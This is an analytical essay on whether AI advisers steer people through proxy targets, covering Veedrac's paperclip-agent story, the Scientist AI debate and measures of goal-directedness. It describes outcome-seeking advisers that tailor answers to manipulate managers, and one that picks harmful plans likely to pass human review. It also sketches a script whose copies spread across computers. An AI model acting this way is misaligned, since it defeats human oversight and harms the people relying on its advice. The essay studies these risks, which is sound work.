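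A third source of lean is that some things are easier to measure than others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a company whose software chooses posts for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the software to pursue only revenue and quality. Hospitals are under similar pressure to favour what they can measure, since computers record how long a patient waits but not whether she understood her diagnosis. If the people who wrote the model's training texts worked under this pressure, the model will learn the same lean from their texts.

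People who took more care would still leave things out of the goals they give machines. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares giving a machine a goal to writing a contract. Contracts are routinely incomplete because covering every case would be impossible or too expensive, some clauses would cost too much to enforce, or one side gains from a gap. Perfect goals for machines are out of reach for similar reasons, so the sensible aim is to design well despite the gaps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also draws on economics, where models of employers and employees show how pursuing measurable proxies can lead people away from what the employer wants.

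A system can favour some options over others even when all are equally good. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated a learner that watches a person choose at random among four options. One pays 1 every time, another pays 4 a quarter of the time, another pays 10 a tenth of the time, and the last pays 100 once in a hundred tries. Each is worth 1 on average. The learner keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth, with more weight on recent payments, and favours the option with the highest estimate. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, it favoured the options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, in that order. It favoured the last one least, presumably because that option's last payment of 100 was usually too long ago to count for much in the estimate. The differences are modest and come from only ten runs, but the learner had no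 false information and gained nothing from favouring any option.

### What a search does to an error in its target

The argument so far has not depended on whether the adopted target was good. Suppose that the true value of a plan, V, follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about one plan in 740 has a V above 3. The staff cannot observe V, but they see a proxy equal to V plus an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0. They compare 1,000 plans and carry out the one with the highest proxy score.

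With no error, the chosen plan has a V of about 3.24 on average, because that is where the highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve tends to lie. If the error has standard deviation s, the proxy scores spread out with standard deviation √(1 + s²), so the winning score averages 3.24 × √(1 + s²). But only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of that score is true value, and the rest is a lucky error. The true value of the chosen plan is therefore on average

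3.24 / √(1 + s²).

The table gives the results for three sizes of error. It also includes a hospital that compares only ten plans, for which 1.54 replaces 3.24.

| Standard deviation of the error | True value, best of 10 | True value, best of 1,000 | Proxy score, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 10.25 |

The more plans the staff compare, the more the error lowers the average V of the plan they choose. A hospital that picked its plan blindly would get an average V of 0 whether or not its target was accurate. An error with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the average by 0.45 (from 1.54 to 1.09) for a hospital that compares ten plans, and by 0.95 for one that compares 1,000. With a standard deviation of 3, choosing the best of 1,000 plans by the proxy gives about the same average V as choosing the best of four by V itself,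 so nearly all the work of comparing them went into finding plans whose errors happened to raise their scores. The manager would not learn this from her annual report, which would show the proxy score of 10.25.

Searching still helps in every row of the table, but this depends on the errors being bell-shaped. Suppose instead that the proxy is exact for 99 plans in 100 and wildly wrong for the hundredth, because a clerk mistyped a forecast. The mistakes vary in size, and some are enormous. A hospital that compares ten plans will probably encounter none of these mistakes, and its average V is about 1.4. A hospital that compares 1,000 will almost certainly encounter several, and it will carry out the plan with the largest mistake in its favour. The true value of that plan is about 0 on average, no better than that of a random plan.

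Staff can also create errors instead of finding them by chance. Wells Fargo measured how many additional accounts its customers opened. According to the accusations that Chin and colleagues cite, the bank rewarded its staff so heavily for raising this number that they set up many fake accounts. Customers who open more accounts may well be more satisfied with their bank, so the number was a reasonable proxy for satisfaction until people began searching for ways to increase it. The employees did this searching themselves, without any AI.

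### How a loss can turn into harm

When errors are independent, a hard search may be wasted effort, but on average it leaves the hospital no worse off than a blind choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how the result can be worse than doing nothing. In their mathematical model, a person cares about several features of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A machine rearranges the world step by step to raise a proxy that includes only some of the features. If this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could raise the proxy further by converting some of that feature into one the proxy includes.

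That may not be a disaster, since the omitted features might be unimportant. Their main theorem gives three conditions under which the process is certain to push the person's overall benefit below any given level. The machine must fully maximise the proxy. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. And for any level of benefit, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Compactness usually holds when each feature matters less the more of it there already is. When it fails, there is some proxy that a machine can maximise without guaranteeing this loss.

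Suppose, for example, that the hospital has 100 staff hours a day to divide between shortening the queue and following up patients after treatment, and that each activity is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. In January, 30 hours go to the queue and 70 to follow-up, for a total of √30 + √70, or about 13.8. The staff have adopted "shorter waiting times", so they move hours to the queue. The total rises to 14.1 when the hours are evenly split, returns to 13.8 when the queue gets 70 hours, and falls to 10 when the queue gets all 100. It can't fall further because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on follow-up, so the theorem's second requirement limits the damage. If every hour were worth the same wherever the staff spent it, moving hours would do no harm.

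A target that leaves something out can look like good advice for months, because results can improve before they get worse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculation for the company with the posts, the overall benefit also grows at first, levels off and then drops quickly, whichever two of the four features the designers choose.

A target can also mislead by counting a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small mistake of this kind is enough to keep a machine from ever reaching its real goal. The machine can stay at a useful halfway point or go on to the goal, which brings a large reward M but is followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. If the target it is scored on also gives some credit for being at the halfway point, a machine that stays there permanently can collect an average reward of M/20. This is more than the average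 from going on, so the machine never goes on. Similarly, short queues are a means to health. A hospital that scores points for them can collect those points every week, whereas a difficult operation that cures somebody counts only once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote about robots, but their proof treats the robot as a black box that raises the proxy, so it could also apply to an organisation. It is doubtful that a real organisation behaves like that. Most nurses, unlike the robot in the proof, would refuse to send a feverish man home to improve a statistic, because they care about things that are not in the plan. Such resistance can fail, as it did at NASA. A committee quoted by Chin and colleagues said that NASA's target of 24 shuttle flights a year contributed directly to unsafe launches. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger that a seal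 would fail in the cold, but managers under pressure from the schedule launched anyway. The staff's other values can delay the outcome the theorem predicts, but how much depends on whether anyone with authority listens to them.

### Advice about goals, and goals that crowd out others

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would be met anyway. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because they may still achieve their goals while becoming less able to set them well. They can also control one goal but not another, as with the hospital in the example, which has firm control of its waiting times but may be losing control of its patients' health.

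The paper describes both helpful and harmful effects. An AI system can suggest goals that people would not have thought of, or make a goal feasible that used to be too expensive. It can also lead people to set bad goals while they remain formally in charge, particularly if they have used such tools for so long that they defer to them. Chin and colleagues consider this most serious for high-level goals, because it is hard to tell that such a goal is wrong when someone sets it, and for a long time afterwards. This seems right, although it contradicts a common intuition about which advice is risky. Hospital staff will notice a bad roster within a week, but if the hospital makes "shorter waiting times" its purpose for the year, they may not notice the mistake until patients who were sent home too early come back.

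The paper also describes goals that shift without anyone deciding to change them. A research community may start out wanting to publish good work and end up wanting to publish as many papers as possible. A person who watches extreme videos selected by a recommender system may still want a fair and peaceful society, but adopt lower-level goals that no longer serve it. However, the paper offers little evidence about advice. It illustrates its framework with reported incidents, some of which fit only loosely. To show that AI tools can make people overestimate what they can achieve, it cites a complaint by an AI director at the chipmaker AMD that the model Claude had performed much worse after an update. That complaint shows that the team's tool worked poorly, but hardly that it had distorted the team's goals.

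In all these cases, the goal is poor in some way. Mitelut and colleagues argue that advice can do damage even when the person's goal is fine and the adviser serves it faithfully. A person picks a goal and tells the adviser, which recommends the action it expects her to approve of most, given that goal. But the action also affects her other possible goals, and other people's, and the adviser's task doesn't require it to count these effects. For example, if she asks how to finish her degree as soon as possible, an honest and competent answer may drop the language course that would have let her work abroad.

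They therefore propose a separate measure of what they call agency. It adds up the person's available goals, each weighted by how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. A plain sum would let a big gain on one goal make up for the complete loss of another, so they add a penalty for every goal that an action makes less valuable or harder to reach. The adviser would then maximise approval plus this measure, and the penalty could be so large that no gain would justify some losses. They admit that the calculation is very demanding, since most of the affected goals belong to other people and the adviser doesn't know them. They suggest checking advice against a list of basic human rights as a practical substitute.

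A second simulation illustrates the loss of options. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that start out equally valuable to her, while random influences from the world raise and lower their values. Without an adviser, she still uses all four about equally by the end. An adviser is then added that recommends the option it expects her to value most, and each recommendation raises that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. She ends up choosing one option almost every time. Restricting the adviser to her initial values, without updates, only partly prevents this. A firm limit on how far the adviser may shift a value preserves the options, a result Mitelut and colleagues themselves call trivial.

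Such a small nudge can matter because nudges in one direction add up, while random pushes largely cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a value is typically about 100 away from where it started. Ten thousand nudges of 1/200 in the same direction move it by 50. Feedback then increases the effect, since an option that has pulled ahead gets more recommendations.

Mitelut and colleagues call this type of result catastrophic for humanity's future, a claim far stronger than their simulation can support. They built in the assumption that recommending an option raises its value, which is sometimes realistic. Once the hospital has evening clinics, for example, another is easier to add. But people also get bored with what they are always told to do, and the simulation leaves this out. By the simulation's own measure, the person is better off with the adviser, because she collects more reward.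 She does lose the use of three options she might have wanted later, and readers will differ on how bad that is. The simulation supports the narrower claim that a truthful adviser with no goal except to recommend what the person values can still move her consistently in one direction.

### People can drop a target

A natural objection is that the manager, unlike a thermostat, can question the target, change it in July or throw it out, so if she keeps it, she is the one steering the hospital. This objection is strong because the capacity to revise goals is a large part of being in control. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who finds the road to the airport blocked. He can still have his holiday if he can change his route, his flight or eventually his destination, but he may lose it if he insists on the original route.

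Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that revision can prevent the loss in their model. At regular intervals, the person looks at the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. At each review she should choose the features that currently matter most to her for the resources they use. If the machine moves slowly enough between reviews, every step is then an improvement, until the features she has picked matter no more than the next one on her list. In the hospital example, an hour spent on the queue in January is worth more than an hour of follow-up, so the advice is good at that point. If the staff move five hours a month, the queue gets 60 hours by July and the total is 14.1, still better than the 13.8 they started with. A manager who reviews the target every three months will see in July that follow-up now deserves the extra hours, and she can stop there.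 If she reviews it only once a year, she will find 90 hours on the queue and a total of 12.6, which is lower than if she had never asked for advice.

This guarantee requires more than a right to change the plan. The person must also see the features that the target leaves out. A manager whose monthly report contains only waiting times could review it every day without noticing the neglected follow-up. The search must also be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted feature only to improve one that the target includes. If the machine might ruin an omitted feature for a negligible gain, the most the person can guarantee herself is to end up no better or worse off, by switching it off at once. Finally, she must still be able to change the target. By the autumn, the hospital has contracts and habits that make this difficult. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about organisations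 that have paid a great deal for an AI system built around one goal and are then reluctant to abandon that goal.

Another remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to forbid the machine from changing anything the target leaves out, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. The manager could tell her staff to shorten waits without discharging anyone earlier or cutting follow-up. This helps with the two dangers she has thought of, but a complete list of things to leave alone is about as hard to write as a complete target.

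Revising a goal also requires a standard that doesn't come from the adviser. If the manager drops "shorter waiting times" in July and asks the same model for a replacement, the new target will have the same bias as the old one. Feeling in charge won't help her notice this. Mitelut and colleagues review research in psychology and neuroscience and argue that people feel any goal they have selected is their own, and that this feeling is weak evidence of where the goal came from.

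Where all these conditions hold, the objection is largely right. The manager sees the target's drawbacks, judges them by her own standard and keeps the target because she agrees with it, so the hospital pursues what she wants. The model still has influence if she would not have thought of the target herself. The power to revise protects only against targets that people would notice and reject. If the cat turns the dial to 35 degrees, somebody will turn it back, but a change from 20 to 21 may last all winter. Similarly, an adviser's tendency to favour some targets can last longest when all the targets look reasonable and their drawbacks don't appear in anyone's monthly report.

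## Is advice safer if it was not chosen for its effects?

Suppose two hospitals adopt "shorter waiting times" on the advice of two different models. One model picked up the phrase from management texts. The other has short queues as a goal and chose its words to achieve it. Both hospitals change the same rosters that year, and an inspector would see no difference between them. But if the managers grew suspicious and began to do the opposite of what they read, the model with the goal would change its answer, while the other would keep repeating its phrase. Karnofsky's hopes for a tool rested on this difference, since a tool has no goal that tricking its user would serve. An essay written ten years later argued that the difference protects people less than they expect.

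### A script for paperclips

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, imagines a builder who has taken every precaution she has read about. Her model only predicts text. It has no goals, no memory between questions and no concept of itself as a particular machine, and it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a stretch. She needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks the model for the best way to get them. Its first answer is to buy them online. When she asks for a better way, it outputs a few lines of code for her to run.

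If she ran the code, it would ask a language model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it would then ask for a program to carry it out, and run that program without showing it to anybody. Veedrac counts this loop as an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model could have written the code without having the goal of creating an agent, as long as it could infer that language models can write simple programs and that the helpful expert whose words it was predicting would know this.

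In the story, the builder reads the code and decides not to run it. Veedrac considers what might have happened if she had run it. The code might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders on Amazon. But the output of one of the many calls to the model might also have pointed out that the calls were badly coordinated, and proposed a task such as keeping track of the remaining time. The next program would have had to rebuild the loop to do this, and later programs could have improved it. In the worst version, copies spread over all the computers the builder can reach, until one well-organised branch shuts down the others. That system is far more capable than any single answer from the model, although the model's answers were never aimed at producing it.

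The argument behind the story has five premises:

1. Training can make a model good at answering a very wide range of questions without giving it any wants.
2. For many goals, one of the most effective things a person can do is to start a process that pursues the goal by itself.
3. A model that answers well enough will therefore sometimes recommend such a process, simply because it is a good answer.
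4. Somebody will carry out the recommendation.
5. A process that pursues one goal hard enough, with few limits on what it can do, will destroy other things that people need.

Veedrac concludes that removing a model's wants does not make its answers safe, because the danger is the ability to find very good answers. In the title's metaphor, this ability is the tiger and agents are only its teeth.

The story makes a good case that an answer can contain an agent even if the model that wrote it is not one. For example, if the hospital manager asks how to shorten waits with the least work for her staff, a model could suggest software that rebooks patients by itself and learns from the results, just because its training texts include many advertisements for such software.

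Veedrac's essay assumes that the answer would be strong enough to be dangerous. A text predictor produces what somebody would plausibly write next, which is often far from the best possible answer, as the advice to buy paperclips online illustrates. Veedrac admits that nobody trained the model to give answers so much better than those it learned from, and calls it a coincidence that a self-improving agent is a very good answer to a question about paperclips. Many steps must also go right for a crude loop to grow into a coordinated swarm. The essay describes these steps vividly but gives little reason to think that a model with ten seconds of thought could manage them. The printed script also misspells a variable name, so each request for code would omit the idea it was meant to implement.

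The story also assumes that somebody runs the script, which has become much easier to believe. In 2022, running unread code from a language model looked careless, though a commenter on the essay pointed out that hobbyists were already connecting GPT-3 to their computers' command lines. Veedrac replied that code from GPT-3 was no threat to humanity and that the worry was about much stronger models. By 2026, millions of people use agents such as Codex, which are built to run model-written code. The builder's choice to read the script and not run it was a safeguard, but people now give it up for convenience.

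Veedrac expects simple prohibitions to fail. If the builder forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling a different model. If she asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, it may help her invent self-replicating machines, which work as intended until someone sends them a harmful instruction. If she limits it to existing technology, it may help her make much better computers, which somebody else then uses to build a dangerous AI. These later cases depend less and less on agents. Very good advice lets people obtain powerful things, some of which are dangerous whoever has them.

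### How much room an answer has

Several readers thought the essay went too far. One pointed out that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous equipment, but the result is a number on a piece of paper. Veedrac answered that the number is safe because it can contain very little other information, whereas a program for making the measurement can contain much more and could be dangerous.

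Builders of AI advisers can limit what a model puts into its advice by restricting the form of the answer, whatever the model's objective. A model that must pick one target from a list of 16 can convey only 4 bits through its choice. A model that writes a thousand-word annual plan chooses among more texts than anyone could list, and many of them contain instructions that the manager would carry out without understanding their purpose. But a restricted answer is less helpful, and it doesn't restrict what people do with it. The target "shorter waiting times" left the model almost no choice, yet the staff still met it by sending patients home too early.

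Another dispute was about how agency relates to optimisation power. One reader summarised the essay as claiming that the two are orthogonal, meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other, and Veedrac accepted this as reasonable. A critical commenter called the claim clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms. The commenter argued that people have to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it, so it is misleading to imagine that all the intelligence goes into the plan and an agent merely executes it. Veedrac replied that the script doesn't work from a finished plan either, since it produces each step on demand. In Veedrac's view, optimisation power lies in the ability to think of a good next step given what has happened so far, while agency is mostly the disposition to take that step.

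The two properties can be separated in principle, as Veedrac says, but the critic is right about how they combine in practice. A plan written in January does not cover a flu outbreak that nobody foresaw, so the staff have to do that part of the optimisation themselves unless the manager consults the model again every week. An adviser that answers once is therefore weaker than an equally intelligent agent that can watch and adjust, but each further question narrows the gap.

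### The case for a machine that only explains

In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warned about the race among leading companies to build AI systems that plan and act by themselves. They proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. Its world model produces theories that might explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training objective doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers. As a further precaution, people can ask it what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments. Companies could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

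*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes in its summary that anyone can turn the system into an agent by asking what to do to reach some goal, doing it, reporting what happened and asking again. The hospital's Monday routine works this way, and Veedrac's script does nearly the same without a person. Bengio and colleagues treat using the system this way as misuse, which calls for guardrails, security and laws.

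The proposal led to a forum debate about how much safety it would bring. A critic liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The critic noted that even a language model can be described as merely predicting the next piece of text, so being able to describe a system as a non-agent tells us little. A defender, who spoke for themselves rather than for Bengio, agreed that there is no sharp line and argued from a spectrum of training methods instead.

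One end of this spectrum is a system that learns from a company's share price while taking many actions a second for years. Training keeps whatever raises the price, so if the system becomes competent at all, it is almost certain to be a powerful agent. Present language models are some way from that end, because they are also trained on results, but on shorter tasks and with less contact with the outside world. The other end is systems that are scored on the output itself, such as whether a prediction matched the data, and never on its effects. Nothing in this training favours outputs that push the world in some direction. The defender allowed for exceptions, because a network can learn to copy an agent's outputs and because nobody understands these systems well enough to rule out accidents.

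The critic accepted the spectrum but doubted that the far end would stay safe as systems became more capable. A system that predicts people's behaviour over long periods must learn how people get what they want, including how they deceive each other, and it might apply this knowledge to itself. Someone else pointed out that less agentic training may need more computing power to reach the same ability, such as finding a cure for cancer. If extra computing power also makes agency more likely, some of the benefit is lost. Nobody in the debate had measured this effect, and its size probably depends on the ability.

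The critic also found a problem that would remain even if all the system's predictions were accurate. Several theories can fit all the data and still imply different answers to the questions people ask, and training for accuracy does not determine which theory the system will use. If most avoidable hospital deaths are due to late treatment under one theory and to infections under another, an honest adviser could recommend either target for years without anyone being able to point to an error. The critic worried that a superintelligent system might exploit this freedom deliberately. But the advice could also lean consistently in one direction without any intent, because the system has to settle on some theory.

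### Does acting on advice make the adviser an agent?

Another participant in the debate made the much stronger claim that a system is an agent if people act in any way on what it tells them, even by running the experiments it suggests. On this view, people cannot benefit safely from advice, because an adviser is harmless only if everyone ignores it.

The defender replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. Such an agent has to say different things depending on how people will react. An honest adviser chooses its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people will do with them. If they react differently, the outcome changes and the answer doesn't. (The defender set aside predictions that make themselves come true.)

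This reply defeats the stronger claim, as the example of a thermometer shows. People put on coats, call doctors and postpone picnics because of thermometer readings. But if a man decided to go out in a T-shirt whenever the thermometer read below zero, its readings would not rise to get him into a coat. If we call the thermometer an agent because people act on its readings, we need another word for things that would change their output to influence what people do.

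A weaker claim still holds, however. A participant asked whether the model and a way of using it might together be an agent, even if neither is one alone. Someone else asked whether an honest adviser could exert optimisation pressure on the world if people used it in the most obvious way, for example by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing that code. It can, even if it only gives true answers. If the question is which program would make the robot collect the most paperclips, the true answer is the best paperclip-collecting program. To answer truthfully, the adviser must search among programs and rank them by how many paperclips the robot would collect. The person put that criterion into the question, and once they install the code, the robot runs the program that the search found.

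An adviser can give advice about effects without choosing that advice for its effects. Like Karnofsky's tool, an honest adviser can compare the effects of a thousand hospital plans and report which would shorten the queue most. It selects the plan for its effects, but it doesn't select the words of its report for their effects on the manager. The defender's argument concerns how the words are selected, but selecting the plan for its effects is enough for Veedrac's argument, because the danger there comes from what the plan does once somebody carries it out.

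### A chess player made of labels

The critic of Scientist AI illustrated the problem with chess. It is easy to train a system that classifies chess moves by quality. This classifier doesn't play chess, but it looks like an agent if somebody calls its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". Renaming the outputs doesn't change the system, so the critic concluded that the classifier and the agent differ only in name.

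Suppose a girl who knows only how the pieces move takes this classifier to a tournament. Before each turn, she reads the labels and plays the move with the highest rating. If the classifier is good, she will beat strong players. In a position with 32 legal moves, picking the best one is worth log2(32) = 5 bits, and she contributes nothing to them beyond trusting the labels. She and the classifier together are also an optimising system in Flint's sense, because if someone knocks over the board and sets it up slightly wrong, she reads the labels for the new position and keeps playing to win. The critic is therefore right that calling a system a classifier does not limit what people can achieve with it, since even someone who adds no skill can use it to play well.

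Suppose the girl's brother borrows the classifier and always plays the lowest-rated move, because he wants to lose quickly and go home. A classifier that only sorts moves will give the same labels as before, and he will lose. A system that chose its labels to win the game would detect what he was doing and give the best move the lowest rating. The classifier's labels depend on how moves affect the game, but not on how the labels affect the person who reads them. The two systems therefore behave differently, but only an unusual user like the brother would reveal this.

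### Three advisers and two managers

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and colleagues, suits this case because it defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition is causal, so an experimenter can in principle apply it by changing how the system's actions affect the world and watching whether its policy changes too. The paper also gives a method for using such experiments to find the agents in a larger system.

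In the hospital example, suppose an adviser can name only two targets, waiting times or infections. One manager adopts whichever target the adviser names, while a contrary manager always adopts the other. Both ask which target did more for patients in last year's trials, and the true answer is infections. The adviser knows which manager is asking. A random adviser tosses a coin, an honest adviser reports the trial result, and an outcome-seeking adviser wants hospitals to work on waiting times.

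| Adviser | Answer to the trusting manager | Her hospital works on | Answer to the contrary manager | Her hospital works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Honest | Infections | Infections | Infections | Waiting times |
| Outcome-seeking | Waiting times | Waiting times | Infections | Waiting times |

Only the outcome-seeking adviser adapts to the manager, so it is the only agent of the three. It tells the contrary manager the truth because the truth brings about the outcome it seeks, so checking its answer to her against the trials would reveal nothing wrong. The honest adviser lets her make a mistake that a well-chosen lie would have prevented. People who want an adviser that never manipulates them have to accept mistakes like this.

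If every manager were trusting, the honest adviser would steer hospitals towards infection control as reliably as the outcome-seeking one steers them towards short queues. The test detects whether an adviser would find a way round people who resisted its influence, not whether it steers them. An adviser that passes as a non-agent can therefore still influence people strongly and consistently.

Whether the experimenter finds an agent also depends on which actions they look at. Suppose the trusting manager asks every Monday which change would shorten the queue most, and makes that change. In March, evening clinics stop helping because the buses no longer run at night. The honest adviser now recommends something else because the true answer has changed, but it still doesn't adapt to how its words affect her. She and the adviser together, however, have changed what they do because their actions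 affect the queue in a new way, so the pair is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, with short queues as its goal. This fits the concession about Scientist AI, because the weekly routine passes the test for being an agent even though the adviser fails it on its own.

A network that stops learning after training can give advice that was chosen for its effects, yet fail to adapt when those effects change. The company that kept whichever answer sold the most scheduling software may ship a network that repeats that answer to everybody, including managers who will do the opposite. If managers' habits changed, the company would notice the fall in sales and train a new version with a new answer, so the company and the network together adapt, though slowly. An experimenter who tests only the network will therefore miss selection for effects that happened before the network was finished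 or that happens between versions.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The adaptation test gives a yes or a no, while the debate about Scientist AI concerned a spectrum. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal. MacDermott also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper with Bengio.

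To make this precise, we need an imaginary system that pursues the goal with an adjustable amount of determination. Let U be a score for how well the goal turns out. In situation s, the imaginary system gives answer a with a probability proportional to

exp(β × the expected value of U after answer a in situation s).

If β is zero, all answers are equally likely. As β grows, the best answers for the goal become more and more likely. Write π_β(a|s) for these probabilities. For a system that gives one answer out of n possible ones, the measure is then

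the maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over the situations that occur and the answers the real system actually gives. The expression in the brackets compares two predictors, one who assumes the goal and one who guesses blindly among the n answers. For a system that takes several decisions, the brackets contain a sum with one such term for each decision. The imaginary system is as random as it can be for the level of success it reaches, which explains the words "maximum entropy". With logarithms to base 2, the result comes out in bits.

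With two possible answers, the highest score is log2(2) = 1 bit. Suppose half the managers are trusting and half are contrary. In this case, the measure gives the scores we would want. The outcome-seeking adviser scores 1 bit for short queues, because assuming that it pursues them predicts every answer correctly. The random adviser scores 0 for any goal that concerns the hospital's target. The honest adviser also scores 0 for short queues, because the same assumption gives predictions that are right for every contrary manager and wrong for every trusting manager, which is no better than guessing. It scores 0 for infection control for the same reason.

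But if all managers are trusting, the honest adviser always says "infections", the hospital always works on infections, and the adviser scores the full 1 bit for infection control. Its behaviour is then exactly what we would see from a system that wanted hospitals to fight infections. The same happens with the leaning model from the previous section, which names waiting times half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over 15 targets. When hospitals adopt every answer, its score for the goal of getting them to work on waiting times is

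½ × log2(½ ÷ 1/16) + ½ × log2(1/30 ÷ 1/16) ≈ 1.5 − 0.45 ≈ 1.05 bits

out of a possible 4, though it only repeats what is common in its training texts. Under fixed conditions, then, the measure picks up steering whether or not anything aimed at the result. To find out whether an adviser selects its answers for their effects, one has to vary how people react to the answers.

A low score can mislead as well. If a hospital manager ignores everything she reads, no answer can affect the queue, so even an adviser that chooses every answer to shorten the queue scores 0 for that goal. The score therefore describes an adviser in a particular setting, and it may rise in a hospital where people act on the advice. A high score means little if we allow any goal, because an adviser that always says the same thing gets the maximum score for the goal of saying that thing. Somebody therefore has to decide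 which goals are worth testing, and the natural choice for an adviser is goals about the world beyond its own words. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for computing the measure, including for cases where the goal is unknown, but demonstrate them only in small-scale experiments.

This is harder for language models, because there are too many possible answers for anyone to write down how each would affect the reader. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, takes a more practical approach and measures how far a model uses its abilities when given a goal. The researchers set tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan, and used smaller subtasks to estimate each model's abilities. A model that could do all the parts but did poorly on the whole task counted as less goal-directed. They tested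 models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts changed it only moderately.

These results concern models from early 2025, and newer ones may use more of their ability. They also measure how fully a model applies itself to a task, which is separate from whether it chooses advice for its effects. A model that uses little of its ability may still slant its answers to please the reader, and one that applies itself fully to the manager's question may have no preference about what she does with the answer. An experiment closer to the hospital case would ask a model the same factual question many times, telling it in half the trials that the hospital will do the opposite of what the answer suggests. An honest adviser would give the same answers in both halves, so a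 difference would be a warning sign. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a capable model that does seek outcomes might not believe the story, or might recognise the test and answer honestly for that reason.

### Which dangers go away

If people could be sure that an adviser chooses its answers only for their truth, their checks would keep working. Suppose a manager's review catches 90% of harmful plans. If an honest adviser mistakenly proposes a harmful plan one time in 100, about one plan in 1,000 will be harmful and get past her, provided the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the gaps in her review. An adviser whose goal requires a harmful plan can think up 50 such plans and show her the one she is most likely to accept. If each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%, so her review gives almost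 no protection against an adviser that can predict which plans she will accept.

This is a large benefit, and it extends to other safeguards. A manager can ask an honest adviser what might go wrong with its plan, consult a second copy, or switch it off, without wondering whether it prepared for these checks. The adviser has no reason to lie about the trials to persuade her, or to make her dependent on it. These are the dangers that Armstrong, Yudkowsky and others feared most in a persuasive oracle.

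The benefit shrinks if people do the searching themselves, as in Karnofsky's proposal to rerun the program until its plans looked safe. If the manager runs an honest adviser a thousand times and keeps the plan with the best forecast that passes her review, she will tend to select plans whose flaws she can't detect in review. The outcome may be much the same as if the adviser had tried to get past her.

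Some dangers remain even if she asks only once. An honest adviser will correctly answer somebody who asks how to build a weapon, unless something else prevents it. It can recommend a plan with side effects that nobody asked about, or start people on a technology that they can't control afterwards. It can also lead them to build an agent by truthfully telling them that an agent would work best. Errors in an adopted target do damage regardless of who made them, because the people pursuing the target do the searching. Veedrac's argument is most convincing here, as a warning that an adviser's honesty limits only what it will do to its user, so the user can still do harm with its answers. This doesn't mean that every strong adviser leads to catastrophe, since the outcome depends on how good its answers are, how much room they have, and whether anyone reads the script before running it.

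It is also unclear whether anybody can build an adviser that does not choose its advice for its effects. Training that scores only outputs makes a system less likely to select its words for their effects, but the companies that sell language models also train them on people's reactions, which moves them along the defender's spectrum towards outcomes. A formal safety argument appeared in 2026 for a disinterested predictor, which has no stake in what its answers bring about. Even such a predictor does not always have a fixed fact to report, because its answer can change what happens. If it tells a hospital that its emergency department will be overwhelmed on Friday, the hospital may call in more staff, or patients may hear the news and stay away, and either response can make the prediction false.

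## Does rewarding accurate predictions reward changing the world?

A forecast for the emergency department is a performative prediction, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Suppose an adviser announces a probability p that the department will overflow on Friday. If it announces 0, nobody prepares, and the department overflows with probability 0.9. If it announces 1, managers call in staff and some patients stay at home, which lowers the probability to 0.4. For announcements in between, let the true probability be 0.9 − 0.5p. An announcement of 0.9 would be wrong once people had reacted to it, because the true probability would drop to 0.45. An announcement of 0.6 would be right, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A prediction that is correct once people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

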